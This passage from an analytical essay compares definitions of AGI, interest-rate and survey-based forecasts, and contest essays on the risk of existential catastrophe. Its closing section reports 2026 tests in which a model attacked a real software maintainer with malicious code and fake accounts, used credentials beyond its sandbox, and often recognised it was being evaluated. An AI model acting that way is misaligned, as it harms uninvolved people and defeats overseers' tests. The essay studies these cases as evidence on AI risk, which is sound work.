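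| | Contest's definition | Future Fund's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with AGI | 20 | 22 |
| Of those, futures with catastrophe | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of catastrophe, given AGI | 15% | 23% |

Both columns describe the same 100 futures. Under the contest's literal wording, the two extra disasters don't change either answer. The rules allowed entrants to reuse an essay from the Future Fund's competition, and those who did had reason to check which definition their numbers were based on.

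### Rival definitions of AGI

Outside Open Philanthropy, most definitions of AGI concern capability. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes the usual distinction, in which transformative AI concerns the scale and speed of change and AGI concerns the versatility of the system. It credits Karnofsky with the idea that the transition would be much faster than earlier revolutions, but neither of his 2016 definitions requires this.

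OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a smaller share of work than the contest's "nearly all", but the Charter requires AI to do that work better than people, and it sets no cost limit. AI that did 60% of valuable work better than people, at ten times the price, would meet the Charter's definition but fail the contest's on both share of work and cost. OpenAI's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

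*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale that rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The scale excludes physical work, and it excludes deployment because laws and public attitudes can delay the use of a capable system. It starts low enough that the paper rated ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* argues that competent AGI would probably be enough for what Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI.

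*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes its standard from psychology. It requires an AGI to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision. Each ability contributes 10% to a total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored just under 60% but got zero for storing new long-term memories. The score makes progress much easier to measure, but it doesn't account for price, so a system could reach 100% and still cost too much to replace anyone. A system with poor hearing would fall short of 100%, but it might do nearly all jobs well enough to count as AGI under the contest's definition.

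Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. He has suggested giving a candidate a wide set of tests and then letting a team search for an ordinary mental task it fails. Minimal AGI has to match a typical person but not a good surgeon or physicist, whereas the contest's definition includes the work of both professions.

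The table also includes two terms from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when the same is true of every occupation.

| Definition | Capability or effect | Tasks covered | Physical work | Cost | Deployment | How one would tell |
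|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Capability | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | Included, read literally | Roughly human cost or less | Not mentioned | No test given |
| Karnofsky's rough "transformative AI" | Effect | Any | Optional | No limit | Enough to cause a transition | Compare the change with past revolutions |
| Future Fund | Effect | Any | Optional | $25 an hour in the imagined world | Enough to cause a transformation | Judge the size of the change; extinction counts |
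| OpenAI's Charter | Capability | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | No limit | Not mentioned | No test given |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Capability | Most cognitive tasks | Excluded | No limit | Not required | Compare with the median skilled adult |
| High-level machine intelligence | Capability | Every task | Included | Below human cost | Not required | No test given |
| Full automation of labor | Capability | Every occupation | Included | Below human cost | Not required | Check each occupation |
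| *A Definition of AGI* | Capability | Ten cognitive abilities | Excluded | No limit | Not required | Score on a set of tests |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | Capability | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Excluded | No limit | Not required | Tests, then a search for failures |

### How far wording moves a forecast

The survey's two terms should describe nearly the same event. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, which removes one possible reason for predicting different dates for the two.

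The 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 nevertheless gave very different answers depending on the wording of the question. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation of labor did not reach 50% until 2116. In a similar 2022 survey the gap was even larger, with dates of 2060 and 2164. These forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap is still good evidence that wording affects the answers, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions to respondents at random.

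The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That would have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. The last few jobs don't matter under the contest's "nearly all" standard, but a forecaster who starts by listing things AI cannot do may still give those jobs too much weight.

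High-level machine intelligence is stricter than the contest's AGI on both coverage and cost, so ignoring the vague conditions on training, AGI should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. A forecaster who relied on the 2047 date would have put the chance of AGI by 2043 at close to 50% or higher, while one who relied on the 2116 date would probably have called it unlikely.

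## How were the two questions answered, and how do the answers stand now?

*AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, was the only winning essay about the date of AGI. It used government bonds to forecast that date, arguing that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

### The interest-rate argument

The argument concerns real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard rule in economics links them to people's expectations:

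r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, and ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%.

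The risk of extinction affects interest rates through ρ. A lender who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year would need at least $20 back on a $10 loan, which is an interest rate of 100%. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how markets price extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

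Since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, the essay also built a model with a chance of arrival each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Earlier arrival dates add to it:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
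|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The risk of extinction hardly affects these results. In the 45% case, raising it from zero to certainty moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bond paying $100 in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner whether transformative AI causes extinction or rapid growth. After extinction nobody can spend the money, and 30 years of 30% growth would make the economy about 2,600 times larger, so $100 would hardly matter. Investors should therefore treat the arrival of transformative AI much like a default by the borrower, and the extra interest they demand should roughly equal the yearly probability that it arrives. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, which matches the 13 points in the table.

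Real rates in the essay's data had never exceeded 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong, and they leaned toward the first. Anyone who thought the markets were wrong could bet against them by shorting government bonds.

The essay forecasts transformative AI, not AGI as the contest defines it, so it doesn't directly answer the contest's question. Investors could expect AGI by 2035 and still accept low interest rates if they didn't expect it to speed up growth much.

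### Would AGI really raise interest rates?

The winners later turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). They added evidence, including forecasts by professional economists for 89 countries, that expectations of growth raise long-term real rates. They also explained why they preferred bonds to stocks. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further.

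The main objection is that the gains from AI may go to a minority. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca describes a model in which AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept less interest.

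Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this in the original essay, replying that the rich carry the most weight in financial markets and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefits for nearly everyone. Both points have some merit, but Maresca's result needs growth of only 11%, which would still be extraordinary. The direction of the effect also depends on the model's details. A year earlier, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that similar expectations would raise rates substantially if each household's share of AI labor depended on its wealth when the technology arrived.

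Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth mostly brings new kinds of goods, such as cures for diseases that are now untreatable, an extra dollar may be more useful in the future than today. People who expect such goods would then have a reason to save.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors earn on the bonds, fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The winning essay would predict that yields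 rise when general AI is expected sooner.

Andrews and Farboodi found that, in the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 points. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, investors' initial estimate would have had to be nearly 3% a year, unless other news kept pushing it back up. The winning essay's reasoning implies that the bond market of 2022 reflected a far lower chance.

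Andrews and Farboodi also doubted this reading and discussed several others. One is that investors made richer by AI may put some of their gains into safe bonds. Another, which Kung and Paron propose with Hanno Lustig in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall after a model release, but Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear pattern of that kind. Daniel Björkegren found a further complication in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025): yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

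Given these studies, the bond market is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Low interest rates are evidence against transformative AI only if good news about AI raises rates, and so far such news seems to have lowered them.

### What has happened to real rates since 2022

Rates have nevertheless risen. The 10-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) put the 30-year rate at about 2.95% in late September. Anyone who bet against long-term bonds at the end of 2022 was right about the direction of rates.

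If AI explained the whole rise in the 30-year rate, investors would have added about 1.35 percentage points to their yearly probability of transformative AI. That compounds to roughly 20% by 2043, on top of whatever they already assumed in 2022.

But the rise has more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked it to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. AI contributes here through the current cost of building data centers, which is little evidence of how rich people expect to be in 2050. In November, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributed a further increase to worries that the Federal Reserve would raise rates to slow inflation. The 20% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what we can infer from the rise, at least within the essay's model.

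### Current forecasts of AGI

People who forecast AI directly now give much higher numbers, though each of them is forecasting something different.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Shane Legg's latest estimate is a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", an agent with the cognitive range of a typical person, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi report that the forecast on one long-running Metaculus question has stayed above 95% since the fall of 2023.

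| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an explosive acceleration in AI progress | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | AI of human-level intelligence | over 95% before 2040 |

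Erdil's forecast of full automation comes closest to the contest's definition because it covers work in general, though it is somewhat stricter, since the definition requires only "nearly all" valuable tasks. Someone who expects an even chance of full automation by 2040 should therefore put the probability of AGI by 2043 above 50%, assuming that AI able to replace all workers would not cost much more than they do. Erdil is the most cautious forecaster in the table, yet the resulting probability is higher than the estimate of about 45% from the contest's most confident judge.

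The AI Futures Project's target is the next closest to the contest's definition. "Virtually all tasks" is close to the contest's wording, and beating top experts is a higher standard than the contest sets. But the forecast is about skill, and doesn't cover what the AI would cost or whether robots could do the physical work as well. Legg's minimal AGI and the Metaculus question are less close to the contest's definition, because an AI could match human intelligence and still cost too much to replace most workers.

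These forecasts make AGI by 2043 look more likely than not, but they are not a fair sample of informed opinion, because people who publish AGI forecasts tend to be those who take AGI seriously.

They are also hard to reconcile with the bond market. An even chance by 2040 is about 5% a year, so if full automation led to explosive growth, the winning essay's model would add about five points to long-term rates. Rates have risen by less than a third of that. Perhaps investors disagree with the forecasters or expect automation to bring slower growth than 30%, or perhaps the link between AI and interest rates doesn't work as the essay assumed.

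### Two ways to estimate the risk of catastrophe

The other five winning essays addressed the second question, the chance of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Two of them worked with probabilities.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* relied on reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to the one in question to suggest how likely it is. These give a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster then adjusts for what is known about AI specifically. This method helps constrain a debate that otherwise depends on long chains of speculation.

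The method is weak because its answer depends heavily on the choice of class. One forecaster might treat AGI as a new technology, and no technology has wiped out humanity yet. After zero disasters in n cases, a common rule of thumb puts the probability of disaster in the next case at 1/(n + 2). Counting 50 comparable technologies gives about 2%, and counting only 10 gives about 8%. This record is also biased, since nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone. A forecaster who instead treats AGI as a more capable species entering another's habitat would probably start with a much higher probability, given how many animal species humans have driven to extinction.

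Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* started from a six-step model of AI catastrophe by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. For catastrophe to occur, advanced AI agents must be feasible, and people must have strong incentives to build them. Safe versions must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use. Some of the unsafe systems must then seek power in damaging ways, their power-seeking must grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that loss must be an existential catastrophe.

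Forecasters usually choose one probability for each step and multiply them. Bates instead used a survey to collect a range of probabilities for each step, drew one at random for every step, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The result was a distribution of possible risks, which Bates summarized with a best estimate of about 1.6%.

A smaller example shows why the figure is so low. Suppose catastrophe takes four steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. The average for each step is 50%, so the usual method of multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 6%. But if the four values are drawn separately, the risk is 2.6% or less in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. The other five, including one with a risk of 41%, raise the average. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, with a smaller chance that it is very high.

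This is useful for a grantmaker to know, because research that reveals which kind of world we live in becomes more valuable. But it does not reduce the overall risk. The average in the example is still about 6%, which is the number to use when calculating expected harm. Bates's 1.6% gives the rare dangerous cases less weight than a plain average would.

Drawing each step separately also assumes that the steps are unrelated. Someone who thinks AI is hard to make safe will often think that unsafe AI is hard to stop. If all four steps in the example were high or low together, the average risk would be about 21%.

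### What groups of forecasters think

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament won Open Philanthropy's separate prize. According to Schukraft, it ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*).

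| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. Both groups' estimates of the risk of extinction are lower than the contest judges' range of about 5% to 50%, but the judges answered a different question. The tournament did not ask participants to assume that anyone builds AGI. It counted only near-total extinction, which excludes machines permanently ruling over surviving humans as dictators, and it included extinction through deliberate misuse of AI.

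The first difference is easy to adjust for. If a superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 50% chance and thought AI could cause extinction only in that case, 0.38% would become 0.76%. The other differences are harder to adjust for, because the organizers did not ask participants how much more likely they thought a catastrophe with survivors was than extinction.

Superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The superforecasters' low estimates of AI's dangers may have rested partly on an expectation of slow progress, though people can misjudge the speed of AI and still be right about its dangers.

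The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues in late 2023 produced higher numbers. The median respondent put a 5% chance on future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked the same question with the added condition that this would happen because humans could not control the AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled probability in mind, so a difference of five points between two surveys of this kind doesn't mean much.

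### Three arguments about how AI learns

The remaining winners attacked particular reasons for fearing a catastrophe.

Quintin Pope addressed the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI might suddenly become far more capable while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, who became dominant very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope replied that this happened because humans began to pass on what they learned, whereas earlier animals lost most of it when they died. AI training already keeps what a system learns, he argued, so AI will not make a similar leap. His argument removes a precedent for a sudden jump, though a jump could have other causes.

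Michael Cohen argued that AI trained purely to imitate people is probably safe, because a good imitator would not do what humans would almost never do, such as carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Cohen later expanded the essay with Marcus Hutter. The argument applies less well to today's leading models, which are trained first on human writing and then with rewards for succeeding at tasks.

David Wheaton estimated the chance of "deceptive alignment" at less than 1% by default. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. It must have long-term goals of its own and understand that it is in training. Wheaton argued that a model would probably learn what its trainers want, and begin to pursue it, before it met either condition.

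### What misbehavior in 2026 shows

Recent tests challenge Wheaton's reasoning but do not refute the conclusion. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model's answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful.

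The incident shows that a model can represent what people want and still act against it, whereas Wheaton's argument depends on that representation leading fairly reliably to good behavior. The incident was not a case of deceptive alignment, because nothing in it suggests that the model had been hiding a long-term goal since its training.

Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its permitted test environment in 39% of scenarios, while the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The improvement is hard to interpret because it could come from better training or from the model recognizing the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in another test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that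 it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A deceptively aligned model would also behave well when it thought it was being tested, so a test that the model recognizes cannot distinguish it from an aligned model.

How far such findings should move an estimate that extends to 2070 depends on how much more likely they are in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. If someone starts at 10% and decides that the July incident was twice as likely in the dangerous world, their estimate should rise to about 18%. If it was only slightly more likely there, the estimate should barely move. The test doesn't measure that ratio, which depends on whether developers will correct such faults as fast as AI becomes more powerful, and on how much damage a misaligned system could do before people stopped it.

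The findings also matter more if AGI comes soon, because an AGI built in 2028 would probably closely resemble the models in these tests, with similar faults and safeguards. One built in 2065 might work quite differently, and its makers would have had decades to study what went wrong in 2026.
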